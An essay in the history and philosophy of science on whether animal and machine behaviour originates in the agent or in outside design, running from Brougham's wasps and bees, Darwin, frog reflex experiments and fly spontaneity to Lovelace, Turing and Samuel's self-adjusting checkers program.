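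The theory is a useful limiting case because it puts a fully conscious intelligence inside the dog, at work whenever the dog acts, yet it is still hard to say that the dog obeys another mind. If the devil is the dog's only soul, the dog is a devil with a poor brain. The knowledge behind an animal's act can belong to someone else only if the animal has a mind of its own that lacks this knowledge. A century later, Henry Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor of England, claimed to find such a mind in a wasp.

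### The wasp that provisions a stranger

In *Dialogues on Instinct*, Brougham presents a conversation set in September 1837 between himself (B.) and his political ally Lord Althorp (A.). He wrote both parts, and he gives A. serious objections. B. prefers the solitary wasp to the honeybee as an example because nobody can suggest that an older wasp taught her.

The wasp makes a hole, lays an egg in it and brings just enough small grubs to feed the larva that will hatch. She does not eat such grubs herself. She has never seen an egg hatch and will be dead long before this one does. B. infers that instinct is blind as well as untaught, because it serves a purpose the animal does not know.

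He overstates her inexperience a little. Every wasp of this kind was once a larva in such a hole and ate the grubs there, but it could hardly have learned from this how to dig the hole, catch the prey and stop at the right number. B. also gives cases where learning is even less likely. Chickens hatched in Egyptian ovens behave just like chickens raised by a hen, and a chick chips its way round the inside of the shell before it has met anyone who could show it how.

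Lord A. suggests that the wasp does know and want something. She may have an appetite for carrying grubs that is satisfied once she has carried as many as the larva needs. People eat because they are hungry, not to make blood. A nursing mother eats for the same reason, and her body produces milk without her planning it.

B. replies that the mother only has to eat, and nature then makes the milk, whereas a bee makes the whole cell herself. For the two cases to match, the mother would have to make the milk "by some process of internal churning" while thinking she was only eating. This reply assumes that the bee does all the shaping and that the properties of wax contribute nothing.

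### The geometry of the bee's cell

A honeycomb has two layers of six-sided cells set back to back. The inner end of each cell is a shallow pyramid of three rhombs, flat plates with four equal sides. The angles of these rhombs impressed Brougham more than the hexagon did, because they are close to the angles that use the least wax.

To see why, take a six-sided tube with walls of width 1 and a flat bottom. Push the centre of the bottom outwards by a distance *x*, and shorten the tube by *x* at every second corner. The cell still holds the same amount, since it gains at the centre what it loses at the corners. The bottom now consists of three rhombs with a total area of (3√3/2)√(1 + 4*x*²), while the six walls together have lost an area of 3*x*. The part of the surface that depends on *x* is therefore

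*A*(*x*) = (3√3/2)√(1 + 4*x*²) − 3*x*.

This is smallest when *x* = 1/(2√2), or about 0.35. The long diagonal of each rhomb is then √2 times the short one, which gives angles of about 109°28′ and 70°32′.

Brougham reports that the astronomer Maraldi measured exactly these angles. The naturalist Réaumur later asked a young mathematician, Koenig, to calculate the angles that would use the least wax, without telling him the measurement. Koenig's answer was 109°26′ and 70°34′. Brougham reworked the problem and found that Koenig had made an error of two minutes of arc and that the bee's angles were correct. He also defended the bee's design against a Berlin academician who thought that cells of other proportions would save more wax, arguing that the academician had failed to account for the cell's lid.

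The comparison between Koenig's calculation and the bee's cell is less impressive than it looks. If the plates are equally thick, an error of two minutes of arc increases the wax needed for the bottom of the cell by less than a millionth, because the area hardly changes near its minimum. Wax edges also aren't sharp enough for anyone to measure so small an angle. Brougham admits in a footnote that Maraldi's figures contain a contradiction. D'Arcy Thompson later explained in *On Growth and Form* that Maraldi had measured roughly 110° and 70°, and had calculated the exact figures from an assumption about the cell's symmetry. If so, the famous agreement was between two calculations, and the angles measured in real cells matched them only approximately.

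None of this refutes B.'s main argument, which he says does not depend on perfect workmanship and could be made just as well with the wasp.

### From a design to a designer

B. argues that the wasp's work serves an end, and that such work requires a mind that knows the end and can bring it about. The wasp's mind does not know the end, so another mind must supply the knowledge, and he can think of no candidate except God.

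He supports the second step with two imaginary cases. A man blind from birth, holding a pencil, moves his fingers to warm them and produces a perfect likeness of someone. A foreigner who knows no English tries out a pen and writes good English verses. B. says that we would infer another mind at work even if this happened every time such a man stretched his fingers. The regularity would rule out luck, but the man would still lack the knowledge needed to produce the likeness or the verses.

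Lord A. asks whether this leads back to Descartes's view of the insect as a mere machine, wound up by a skilful mechanic. B. denies it. He argues that human builders rely on plans, rulers and plumb lines because they cannot trust their hands, but the bee has no tools except her own limbs and feelers, so her operation is "all mind together". He is willing to say that the insect's mind is itself the machine.

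That separates him from Descartes, whose animals had no minds, but leaves him nearer to Leibniz's spiritual automaton. It also weakens the claim that an inner mover keeps an animal from being a machine, because an inner mover can be mental and still lack the purpose that its movements serve. The wasp's own will moves her limbs and she knows she is carrying a grub, but in relation to the larva she is as much an instrument as Fénelon's watch.

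### Lord A.'s general laws

Lord A. repeatedly makes a simpler proposal, that God might have given minds their laws once and for all, as he gave matter certain laws at the creation. Nobody thinks God has to steer each falling stone. The laws of minds might include one that this kind of wasp will enjoy carrying grubs to a certain place, up to a certain number.

B. first objects that a mind that neither knows nor intends anything is a contradiction in terms. But A. is not proposing such a mind, since, as he points out, the bee knows she is carrying wax to a particular place and means to put it there. She doesn't know a further consequence of what she does, just as people eat without thinking of the blood that eating produces.

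B. then describes how peculiar the appetite would have to be. The wasp would want the eleventh grub as much as the first but have no wish for a twelfth, and she would take no pleasure in putting one even slightly to the side of the hole. This complaint is fair, because A. adjusts the hypothesis to fit each new fact. But B.'s own hypothesis fits every fact without adjustment, since God could make a wasp do anything, so it can't be used to predict what wasps will do.

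B.'s last objection concerns flexibility. When the naturalist Huber obstructed his bees, they changed the length and width of their cells to suit the new conditions. A law for such a creature would have to require it to follow instinct until something got in the way and then to use reason. B. thinks only a creature that was reasoning all along could know when to switch. He compares such a creature to a messenger who walks straight on until he sees a signpost, and who is just as rational before he reaches it as after.

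This does not follow, because a thing can respond to a condition without understanding it. The governor of a steam engine closes a valve when the engine runs too fast, and nobody in 1837 thought governors reasoned. Samuel Taylor Coleridge had already described instinct in a way that avoids the difficulty. In *On Instinct in Connexion with the Understanding*, he treats the power of adapting means to ends as a matter of degree, the lowest being a caterpillar's stomach, which selects what it can use from a leaf. He thinks the animal's organisation fixes the purposes of instinct in advance, even when the means vary.

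B. speaks last in the dialogue, but *Lord Brougham's Dissertations on Subjects of Science Connected with Natural Theology*, an 1839 review in The Spectator (a weekly named after Addison's paper), suggested that Lord A. might have had the better argument.

### Directed now or designed beforehand

At one point B. treats the whole disagreement as unimportant, saying it "seems an immaterial distinction" whether God exercises the missing knowledge "beforehand and once for all" or continually. He is right if the only question is whose knowledge it is, since it is God's on both accounts.

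But he cannot consistently say this, because he has been relying on the distinction. To explain why bees differ from falling stones, he argued that the stone shows only a design that somebody completed long ago, while the bee shows design taking place as we watch. He likewise said that the watch found on a common, in William Paley's example, proves that there was a watchmaker but not that he is still at work. If it makes no difference when the knowledge was exercised, then the bee is in the same position as the watch, and Lord A.'s general laws are enough.

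B. has one argument for continual direction that does not rest on this contrast. He says we cannot conceive of God acting through an animal that does not yet exist. But clockmakers do something close to this when they set an alarm for the next morning.

The difference between designing the wasp beforehand and directing her as she acts is important to whether she acts on her own principle. If the outside mind had designed her and withdrew just before she set off, she would still fetch grubs, because whatever guides her would be in her. If it had been directing her, she would stop or blunder about when it withdrew. In the first case she is at least the present source of what she does, but in the second she is closer to a marionette, even though she wills each movement.

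No one can carry out that test on God, but animals' mistakes, which Lord A. raises near the end, offer a weaker one. Flies lay their eggs on stapelia flowers, which smell like rotting meat, but the maggots cannot live there. Lord A. says the fly could not make this mistake if God were directing it at that moment, but a general law that makes flies follow the smell would lead to it. Cudworth had already used errors and bungles to make the same argument.

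B. answers that God also made the general law, so a faulty law is no easier to reconcile with a perfect lawgiver than a mistake in a particular case. In either case, he says, we have to suppose that further knowledge would remove the difficulty. He adds that physiologists assume the spleen has a use, although they have not found it.

This defence of God's perfection applies equally to both views, but it misses what the mistake reveals about the fly. She goes wrong exactly when the smell is present without the meat, as something following a fixed rule would. A director who could see the flower would have no reason to fail there in particular. God could still direct the fly exactly as a fixed rule would, but then the direction would make no observable difference. The evidence from mistakes therefore favours outside design over outside direction.

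Brougham also claimed Newton's authority for continual direction. He dated the query to 1717, when Newton was in his seventy-fifth year, and so stressed that this was a view of Newton's old age. The biographical entry *Newton, Isaac* traces the query to the Latin edition of 1706. The date matters little, because the query's wording is ambiguous.

### What later observers found

Brougham dismissed the idea that hexagonal cells begin as round ones, writing that no bee in the world ever made a cylindrical cell. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) describes a Mexican bee, *Melipona*, that raises its young in nearly regular cylindrical cells. It stores honey in large, almost spherical cells, with flat walls wherever two spheres would otherwise cut into each other. Bumblebees make rougher, rounded cells that stand apart. Darwin saw these as a series of steps from a simple instinct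 to the honeybee's.

Darwin also worked out that if bees hollowed out equal spheres at the right distance from one another, in two layers, and built flat walls where the spheres met, they would get six-sided cells with bottoms of three rhombs. The spacing would produce the angles that use the least wax, without any bee having to aim at them. Brougham had rejected an explanation of this kind. When Darwin gave bees a thick strip of wax, they dug small round pits, widened them into basins, and began to raise flat walls once the basins met. In a very thin strip, the bees on each side stopped before they broke through, as though they could sense the thickness.

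Natural selection could then improve the work gradually. Darwin cites an estimate that bees use twelve to fifteen pounds of sugar to secrete one pound of wax, so colonies that wasted less wax would do better and send out more swarms. Workers do not normally breed, so they cannot pass on their skill, but Darwin argued that selection acts on the family as a whole. The queen and drones of a successful colony pass on the traits that led its workers to waste less wax.

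Biologists still disagree about whether the bees or forces in the wax make honeycomb cells hexagonal. Karihaloo, Zhang and Wang reported in *Honeybee combs* (2013) that new cells are circular and soon turn into rounded hexagons. They attributed the change to wax, warmed by the bees, flowing where neighbouring cells join. Francesco Nazzi argued in a 2016 paper that forces in the wax could do this only if the bees had first surrounded each cell with six others of the same size, and he proposed a building rule that would lead them to do so.

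If Karihaloo and his colleagues are right, Brougham's contrast between the bee and the nursing mother fails, because the bee also leaves part of the job to nature. If the bees' own building matters more, the contrast partly holds. Neither account requires a bee, or anything directing her, to know the angles.

The cell is not quite optimal either. In 1964 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth showed that a bottom made of two hexagons and two rhombs would have a slightly smaller area than one made of three rhombs. The saving is far below one per cent, too small to matter to a hive. It still counts against inferring a perfect geometer from a perfect cell, while so small a shortfall is compatible with natural selection.

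The wasp example has held up better as natural history, since the mothers of many solitary species do provision young they never see. But a related story has made wasps look more mechanical than they are. A *Sphex* wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she goes in to inspect it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, supposedly every time the experimenter moves it. Fred Keijzer's *The Sphex story* (2013) traced how philosophers and cognitive scientists kept repeating this anecdote and leaving out contrary evidence. Jean-Henri Fabre, who first did the experiment, had found that some wasps soon took the cricket straight in. Brougham's belief that all animals of a kind work alike was also too simple.

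### Selection in place of the directing mind

Brougham was right that an animal can serve an end it knows nothing about, without a teacher or relevant experience, but wrong to think that some other mind must therefore know the end. Natural selection can fit an instinct to an end that nobody knows, because animals whose inherited habits happened to work left more offspring.

Brougham did not see how much depended on that inference. He has B. say that the argument for any designer in the universe has the same foundation as the argument for God's direction of the bee: if we had done such a thing, we would have meant to. An explanation of the bee's cell without a designer therefore weakens both arguments. A believer can still suppose that God set up the laws by which selection works, which would be Lord A.'s position with much more general laws than one about wasps and grubs.

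Only the first half of the old reply remains. The wasp has a mover inside her, but we have no evidence that any mind directs it. Her past still fixed how she responds, so she is as much a product of outside design as before, if "design" can include a process without a purpose. This doesn't show that she isn't a machine, since the same is true of a wound clock. But the clock's purpose belongs to the person who wanted to know the time. If provisioning the hole has a purpose at all, then under natural selection there is no one outside the wasp it could belong to.

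Darwin gives an example that lies between the two. Young pointers sometimes point at game on their first outing, because breeders have made the habit hereditary. He remarks that the dog no more knows that it is helping its master than the white butterfly knows why she lays her eggs on a cabbage leaf. Unlike the butterfly's egg-laying, the dog's pointing serves a purpose that breeders had in mind, but both animals act from inherited dispositions that are now their own, with nobody steering them.

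## Experiments on whether animal behaviour needs an outside stimulus

A young pointer on its first outing needs game to point at. Selection explains how the dog came to respond as it does, but not whether animals ever act without a stimulus. Experimenters can study this directly by applying a stimulus, withholding it, or cutting the nerves that carry its signal. In the nineteenth century, they mostly worked on frogs with some or all of the brain removed.

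### The frog that changes feet

The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported the most famous of these experiments in his 1853 book on the sensory functions of the spinal cord, *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere*. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein 2016) describes the procedure that later manuals gave to students. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves its spinal cord, hangs the frog from a hook, and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog now usually wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against any surface it can reach.

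Earlier physiologists, such as Marshall Hall, had explained the first wipe as a reflex. The acid starts a nerve signal that passes through the spinal cord, and the cord sends another signal to the muscles. Pflüger thought this could not explain why the frog changes feet, finding a new means to the same end. He concluded that the cord has a consciousness of its own. The English biologist T. H. Huxley, in *Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul* (1870), reports that Pflüger was prepared to say that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls.

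The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements before the operation and was only repeating them. But Huxley describes a movement that a frog is unlikely to have practised. If someone pulls one leg of a headless frog up at a right angle to its body and puts acid on that leg, the other leg gradually rises until it can rub the acid off.

Lotze's failure to explain this does not prove Pflüger right, because the cord may contain a general method of aiming that also works for unfamiliar positions. Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman found evidence of one in *The Spinal Frog Takes into Account the Scheme of Its Body during the Wiping Reflex* (1980). They separated a frog's spinal cord from its brain and irritated a forelimb. When they moved the forelimb, the frog adjusted the aim of its hind leg to match. A mechanism that receives signals about where the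 limbs are could do this without previous practice at each position. The result does not settle whether such a mechanism also feels anything.

Friedrich Goltz, another German physiologist, tried a test that did not depend on how intelligent a movement looked. He slowly heated frogs in water. Those with brains became restless and tried to escape, while those without brains sat still until the heat killed them. Goltz took this as evidence that the spinal cord cannot feel. George Henry Lewes, Pflüger's main English ally, pointed out that a brainless frog in the warm water still reacted to acid. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* replied that gradually heated water is a very slight stimulus, while even dilute sulphuric acid is a very strong one. This explains the difference without assuming that the cord can feel, but it also weakens Goltz's test, because a cord that barely responds to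 slow heating might still feel the acid.

Pflüger and his critics argued about what happens between stimulus and movement. The experimenter supplied the stimulus in all these experiments, so none of them showed a frog starting to move by itself.

### What the brainless frog stops doing

Lewes at first proposed two signs of will, choice and spontaneity. The frog seems to show choice when it changes feet. Lewes called an act spontaneous if it was "prompted by some inward impulse, and not excited by an outward stimulus", and the frogs showed much less evidence of this. Huxley's 1870 paper and his 1874 lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, describe what frogs could do after different operations.

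| What the operation removes | What the frog does when something stimulates it | What it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole brain | Wipes off acid, even from a leg in an unusual position | Lies wherever someone puts it |
| All but the hindmost part of the brain | Also turns over when laid on its back, and swims when thrown into water | Sits upright without stirring |
| Only the cerebral hemispheres, at the front | Also balances, and jumps round obstacles | Sits still, and starves rather than feed itself |

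Huxley's most striking example was a frog without cerebral hemispheres. Placed on someone's hand, it crouches quietly. If the hand turns very slowly, the frog moves its forepaws to the edge to keep from slipping. As the hand keeps turning, the frog climbs carefully, one leg at a time, until it balances on the edge, and then moves onto the back of the hand, where it sits securely. Huxley compared the frog's coordination to a rope-dancer's, as Fénelon had compared that of hunted animals.

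Other movements of such frogs depended just as much on a stimulus. Goltz found that the frog croaked when he stroked a certain part of its back, and Huxley adds that it never croaked otherwise. The frog seemed blind, yet if someone irritated its hindquarters while a book stood between it and the light, it jumped past the book on one side or the other. When Goltz placed an upturned jar over a frog swimming to the surface, the frog swam back down, out from under the jar, and came up beside it. A bibliographical summary of Goltz, in *Beiträge zur Lehre von den Functionen der Nervencentren des Frosches* (1869), gives his general finding as an absence of volitional powers "except after stimulation".

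An intact frog may need its hemispheres to start moving even if its own actions do not begin there. Lewes had a good objection to concluding that an action begins in one part of the brain because it stops when that part is destroyed. Destroying the medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain, stops breathing, but breathing also needs lungs and blood, so the medulla alone does not produce it.

Huxley's observation was also less general than he thought. In 1887 the physiologist Max Schrader reported that frogs without cerebral hemispheres moved about unprompted and caught flies if he had spared the parts of the brain just behind them and given the animals time to recover. Some of the stillness Huxley described may therefore have come from additional damage or the shock of surgery.

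Lewes eventually stopped treating spontaneity as a sign of will. He came to think that people call an action spontaneous when its stimulus is internal or unrecognised. We call a dog's tail-wagging spontaneous both when it is dreaming and when it sees its master, although in the second case we can easily identify the stimulus. Lewes had a motive for changing his mind, since he wanted to credit the spinal cord with will and his frogs were not spontaneous. His point was still fair, because an observer who sees no trigger may have missed one.

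### Huxley's steam-whistle

In the 1874 lecture, Huxley used the frogs to argue that there is no evidence that consciousness moves an animal's muscles, since a frog without consciousness walks, hops and swims "quite as well" as one with it. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the working of the engine without affecting its machinery. He thought the same was true of people. In his view, when someone decides to raise an arm, a brain state causes the movement, and the feeling of deciding is only a sign of that state.

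Unlike Descartes, Huxley believed that animals probably feel. They have a less developed form of the organ on which human consciousness depends, and he doubted that anything as complex as consciousness had appeared suddenly in humans. He called animals and people "conscious automata", but he was also willing to call them free. On his view, a greyhound off the leash is free to chase a hare because nothing stops it from doing what it wants, even though light from the hare caused both the chase and the wish to catch it.

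Huxley had no direct evidence that his frogs were unconscious, so he relied on an analogy with people whose spinal cords have been injured. Such a person cannot feel or move his feet, but his legs draw up when someone tickles his soles. Huxley inferred that the lower part of a human cord is not conscious, and that a frog's probably isn't either. He admitted that no one could logically refute the claim that the severed cord was conscious but unable to report it.

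Even if the frogs were unconscious, the comparison supports less than Huxley claimed. By his own account, a frog without hemispheres swims as well as a whole frog once it is in the water, but starves beside its food. At most, the operations show that an animal can respond skilfully to a stimulus without consciousness, not that consciousness makes no difference to whether it begins to act.

Lewes thought the experiments forced a choice between granting will to headless frogs and treating intact animals as unconscious machines, because he expected to find in a headless frog any behaviour that someone picked as the sign of will. Huxley avoided this choice by denying that any behaviour shows consciousness at work. Klein argues that no further experiment could have decided between them, since each interpreted the results through an assumption that the results did not test. According to Klein,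 most physiologists had sided with Huxley by the end of the century because explaining behaviour through reflexes led to productive research, although nobody had refuted Lewes.

### James's loaded dice

William James also complained, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), that the two sides' arguments "may mutually eat each other up to all eternity". He thought the difference between whole frogs and frogs without cerebral hemispheres offered a way to settle the dispute. An experienced physiologist can make a frog without hemispheres croak, crawl, swim or stop almost at will, because each stimulus produces its own response. The same signal may make a whole frog leap, croak, sink or swell up without moving, and no one can predict which.

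James thought this unpredictability had both an advantage and a drawback. A nervous system with a few fixed responses performs them reliably but can handle little else. One that responds to slight differences can adapt to almost anything, but very small causes can also make it act wrongly. James compared the actions of such a brain to throws of dice. Useful actions should come up no more often than useless ones unless something loads the dice.

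He proposed that consciousness biases the choice among possibilities the brain supplies. Attention strengthens some and suppresses others according to what the animal cares about. On this view, an animal must select from its internal variation for an action to be its own, so the variation alone is not enough.

James offered three pieces of circumstantial evidence that consciousness affects behaviour. Consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and faintest when we act from habit, as we would expect if it helped settle undecided cases. Animals with brain injuries gradually recover useful behaviour, as though something were correcting their mistakes. And pleasure generally accompanies what is good for an animal, and pain what harms it. James argued that if feelings had no effects, natural selection would not have favoured this pattern, and burning might just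 as well have felt pleasant.

The argument from pleasure and pain is the strongest of these, because Huxley's theory leaves unexplained why pleasure tends to accompany what benefits an animal and pain what harms it. James's broader claim, that consciousness must be useful because it evolved, is weaker. The philosopher Frank Jackson pointed out in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) that polar bears evolved heavy coats because warm coats are unavoidably heavy, even though the weight is a burden. Consciousness could likewise be a by-product of a useful brain. A mechanism that detects and corrects its own errors might also explain how injured animals recover, without any need for feeling.

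James based the comparison with dice on how whole frogs behave. He could not test whether a brain left to itself behaves like dice, or even whether an animal's nervous system can produce an organised movement without a stimulus for each part of it.

### The locust's flight rhythm

A beating wing might depend on a chain of reflexes. Raising the wing would stretch sense organs at its base, these would trigger the downstroke, and the downstroke would trigger the next upstroke. Each movement would then need a stimulus, but one from the animal's own body.

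In *The Central Nervous Control of Flight in a Locust* (1961), Donald Wilson tested whether locust flight is a chain of reflexes, in which sensory signals from one wing movement trigger the next. He cut off the sensory signals from the wings and recorded the activity of the flight muscles and the nerves that drive them. A chain of reflexes should have stopped, but the signals to raise and lower the wings kept alternating at roughly half the normal rate. The locust's nervous system can therefore produce the basic flight rhythm without sensory feedback from each wingbeat.

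Wilson still had to stimulate the animal to get the rhythm going, for instance by blowing on its head. In 1965 he and Robert Wyman tested whether such stimulation also supplied the timing, by stimulating the nerve cord with electrical pulses at random intervals. The flight muscles still received an organised pattern, which the irregular pulses could not have provided.

Harald Wolf and Keir Pearson showed in 1988 that, in intact locusts, signals from the wings help to time the muscles that raise them, so the rhythm Wilson recorded was only part of normal flight control. But Wilson's result against the reflex chain still holds, because the rhythm, once something has started it, continues by itself like a wound clock.

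### Flies in a white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Alexander Maye, Chih-hao Hsieh, George Sugihara and Björn Brembs looked for actions that start without a stimulus. They attached fruit flies to a device that measured the turning force each fly produced as it flew on the spot, and recorded each flight for about half an hour. Some flies flew inside a plain white drum, where trying to turn changed nothing they could see. For comparison, other flies could move a single dark stripe by trying to turn.

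The flies in the white drum kept making sudden turns. The researchers then asked whether these were simple random noise, such as one gets from a radioactive source. If a fly had the same small chance of turning at every moment, the probability of a gap longer than *t* seconds between turns would be

*P*(gap > *t*) = *e*^(−λ*t*),

where λ is the average number of turns per second. Long gaps would then be extremely rare. If, to take invented figures, one gap in ten lasted more than a second, only one in ten billion would last more than ten seconds.

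The flies instead turned in bursts with long gaps between them. Their behaviour was closer to a pattern in which the probability of a gap longer than *t* falls as a power of *t*. For example, if that probability is inversely proportional to *t* and one gap in ten lasts more than a second, one in a hundred lasts more than ten seconds. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, also forecast the turning force better than linear ones. The researchers concluded that the fly's brain generates turns through an unstable system, in which small differences can grow into different behaviour.

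These results count against the idea that a fly only responds to its surroundings, with some noise added. They do not exclude chance, because an unstable circuit in the brain could turn internal noise into this pattern. The surroundings were also not completely featureless, since the fly could still feel the tether and the air moved by its wings. Lewes would have said there might be an unrecognised stimulus. But steady conditions cannot explain why a fly turns at one moment and not another. An outside trigger would have to vary in step with the turns, and nobody has identified one.

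In *Towards a Scientific Concept of Free Will as a Biological Trait* (2011), Brembs proposes using the term "free will" for the ability to behave differently in the same circumstances, which different animals have to different degrees. He rejects the idea of a will that stands outside physical causes.

The white drum may also make flies look more spontaneous than they usually are. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (2013), Andrea Censi, Andrew Straw, Michael Dickinson and colleagues found that a single feature of what a freely flying fly saw could explain 93 per cent of its decisions to turn. They concluded that relatively few turns in free flight come from a spontaneous process, contrary to earlier suggestions. The two results are compatible, because a fly can turn when there is nothing to see and still respond mostly to what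 it sees at other times.

In *Descending Control and Regulation of Spontaneous Flight Turns in Drosophila* (2024), Ivo Ros, Jaison Omoto and Dickinson identified four neurons, two for each direction, that appear to be enough to send the commands for these turns from the brain. They also found a pair of neurons that suppresses turning, perhaps when a fly stops searching one area and sets off for another. These findings support the claim that the fly has a circuit for producing spontaneous turns. What makes the four neurons fire at a particular moment is still unknown, so the study does not settle how much chance is involved.

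### Untriggered but still designed

The fly experiments are good evidence that behaviour can begin without an outside trigger, but not that it is free of outside design. A fly that changed course only in response to a cue would search badly for food, so natural selection could favour flies that turn without one. The neurons that suppress turning seem to be part of the same inherited arrangement.

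Evolution leaves some parts of an animal's design unsettled, however. In *A Neurodevelopmental Origin of Behavioral Individuality in the Drosophila Visual System* (2020), Gerit Linneweber and colleagues compared fruit flies with nearly identical genes, raised in the same conditions. The flies that consistently walked straighter towards a dark stripe had less symmetrical wiring in one part of the visual system, a difference that arises by chance as the brain develops. Neither evolution nor a breeder selected a particular fly's wiring, but the fly did not choose it either, and the wiring still fixed in advance how the fly would respond.

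Chance at the moment of action raises a similar difficulty. A radioactive atom decays with nothing to set it off, yet nobody thinks it acts on its own principle in any sense that matters for responsibility. The fly's turns follow a more complicated pattern, but that is not enough to set the fly apart, since a dripping tap can also behave as an unstable nonlinear system and drip at irregular intervals that are not simple noise. If the fly has a better claim than the tap to act on its own principle, it must be because of what its turns do for it or because something in it selects among them, as James thought consciousness did, and the record of when the fly turned is not enough to establish either.

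## Whether built machines only do what they are told

People have long objected that a machine does only what its maker tells it to do, so anything clever in its behaviour is really the maker's. They object because the maker chose the machine's parts and wrote its instructions, and so can list what went into it much more completely than anyone can for a fruit fly.

### The flute player and the chess player

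In 1738 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson showed the Paris Academy of Sciences a life-size figure that played the flute. Bellows blew air through its mouth, and a turning cylinder worked its lips, tongue and fingers. He also built a duck that flapped its wings, ate grain and seemed to digest it, although the droppings were fake. The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie cited both machines in *L'Homme machine* (1747), which extended Descartes's view of animals to people. He argued that if the flute player had taken more skill to make than the duck, a talking machine would take even more, but no longer seemed impossible.

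*Brute* includes a Cartesian argument that cites Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing automaton, first shown in Vienna in 1770. According to the argument, the body of even the lowliest animal is a far finer mechanism than Kempelen's, so we should expect its actions to be more surprising than those of a wooden chess player. *Brute* treated the machine as genuine in 1797, though the English author Philip Thicknesse had argued in 1784 that someone was hiding in it.

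The hidden player followed the game from below and worked the figure's arm, so the figure was directed from outside even though the player sat inside the cabinet. Vaucanson's flute player had no one directing it, but its cylinder fixed the tune before the performance began.

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a mind must be controlling Maelzel's chess-playing automaton. He wrote that each step of a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows from the numbers it is given at the start, whereas no move in chess has to follow from the one before. Poe was right that a person controlled the automaton, but wrong that a machine couldn't play chess, because a machine can use each of the opponent's moves as a new input to its calculation.

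### What Lovelace denied

Babbage also designed, but never finished, a general-purpose calculating machine called the Analytical Engine, which would take instructions from punched cards. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an account of it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added notes much longer than the original. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any truths.

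People often quote this as though she thought the engine could never produce anything new. But the same note sets out how it would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. In her numbering, each one comes from the earlier ones through the equation

0 = −½ · (2*n* − 1)/(2*n* + 1) + *B*₁ · 2*n*/2 + *B*₃ · 2*n*(2*n* − 1)(2*n* − 2)/(2·3·4) + … + *B*₂ₙ₋₁.

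With *n* = 1 this gives *B*₁ = 1/6. With *n* = 2 it becomes 0 = −3/10 + 2*B*₁ + *B*₃, so *B*₃ = −1/30. The engine could have gone on to numbers nobody had calculated. Lovelace told Babbage she wanted this example because the engine would get the answer without a human head and hands having worked it out first. She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could put the relations between notes into a suitable form.

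Lovelace accepted that the Analytical Engine could produce new results, but she denied that it could supply the method. For the Bernoulli numbers, the method was the equation and the order of the operations. Her claim was about outside design, and it was true of the engine she described, because whoever prepared the cards would have supplied every method. She had no example of a machine that changed its own methods.

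### Turing's replies

Alan Turing answered what he called "Lady Lovelace's objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first pointed out that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think a machine could originate anything, but she had not said that no machine ever could.

He then took up the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. If we deny a machine credit for an idea because it can be traced back to a teacher, we must deny human pupils credit for the same reason, though this doesn't show that machines originate anything.

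Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. This is weak evidence of originality, since dice surprise us too. His better point was that knowing a fact does not mean knowing all its consequences, though he thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume it does. Deriving consequences therefore takes work, and a machine that starts from what we gave it may still do most of the work needed to reach a result.

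Turing's most important reply concerns machines that learn. He proposed building a simple program like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although he may be able to predict some of what it does. Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform" doesn't fit such a machine, because the teacher gets behaviour he would not have known how to specify step by step. But the teacher has still chosen what to reward, much as a dog trainer can teach a dog to fetch what he wants while knowing very little about what happens in its brain.

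Turing also compared a mind receiving an idea to a pile of uranium receiving a neutron from outside. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it multiplies until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were below the critical size, producing less than one idea for each idea they received, and that animals' minds were well below it. He asked whether a machine could be above it but did not claim to know. In this comparison the first neutron comes from outside even in the largest pile, so originality depends on how much a mind adds to what it receives.

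### The checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had built a learning machine of roughly this kind by 1959. His program played checkers by looking several moves ahead and giving each position it reached a score of the form

*S* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆,

where each *f* measures a feature of the position, such as control of the centre, and each *w* is the weight that the program gives to it. The program compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead. If the two differed, it adjusted the weights to bring them closer. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved unhelpful. Samuel reported that it learned to play better than he did in eight or ten hours.

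Samuel had supplied the list of features but did not know the right weights, so the program's skill did not come from his own skill at checkers. The program could have made its scores agree perfectly by giving every position the same value, without learning anything about winning. To discourage this, Samuel gave the advantage in pieces a large weight that the program could not change. The program learned its other weights in relation to this measure of success, which he had fixed.

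In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, cited learning programs such as Samuel's as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He added that machines act so fast that people may not understand what has gone wrong until it is too late to stop it. He therefore warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

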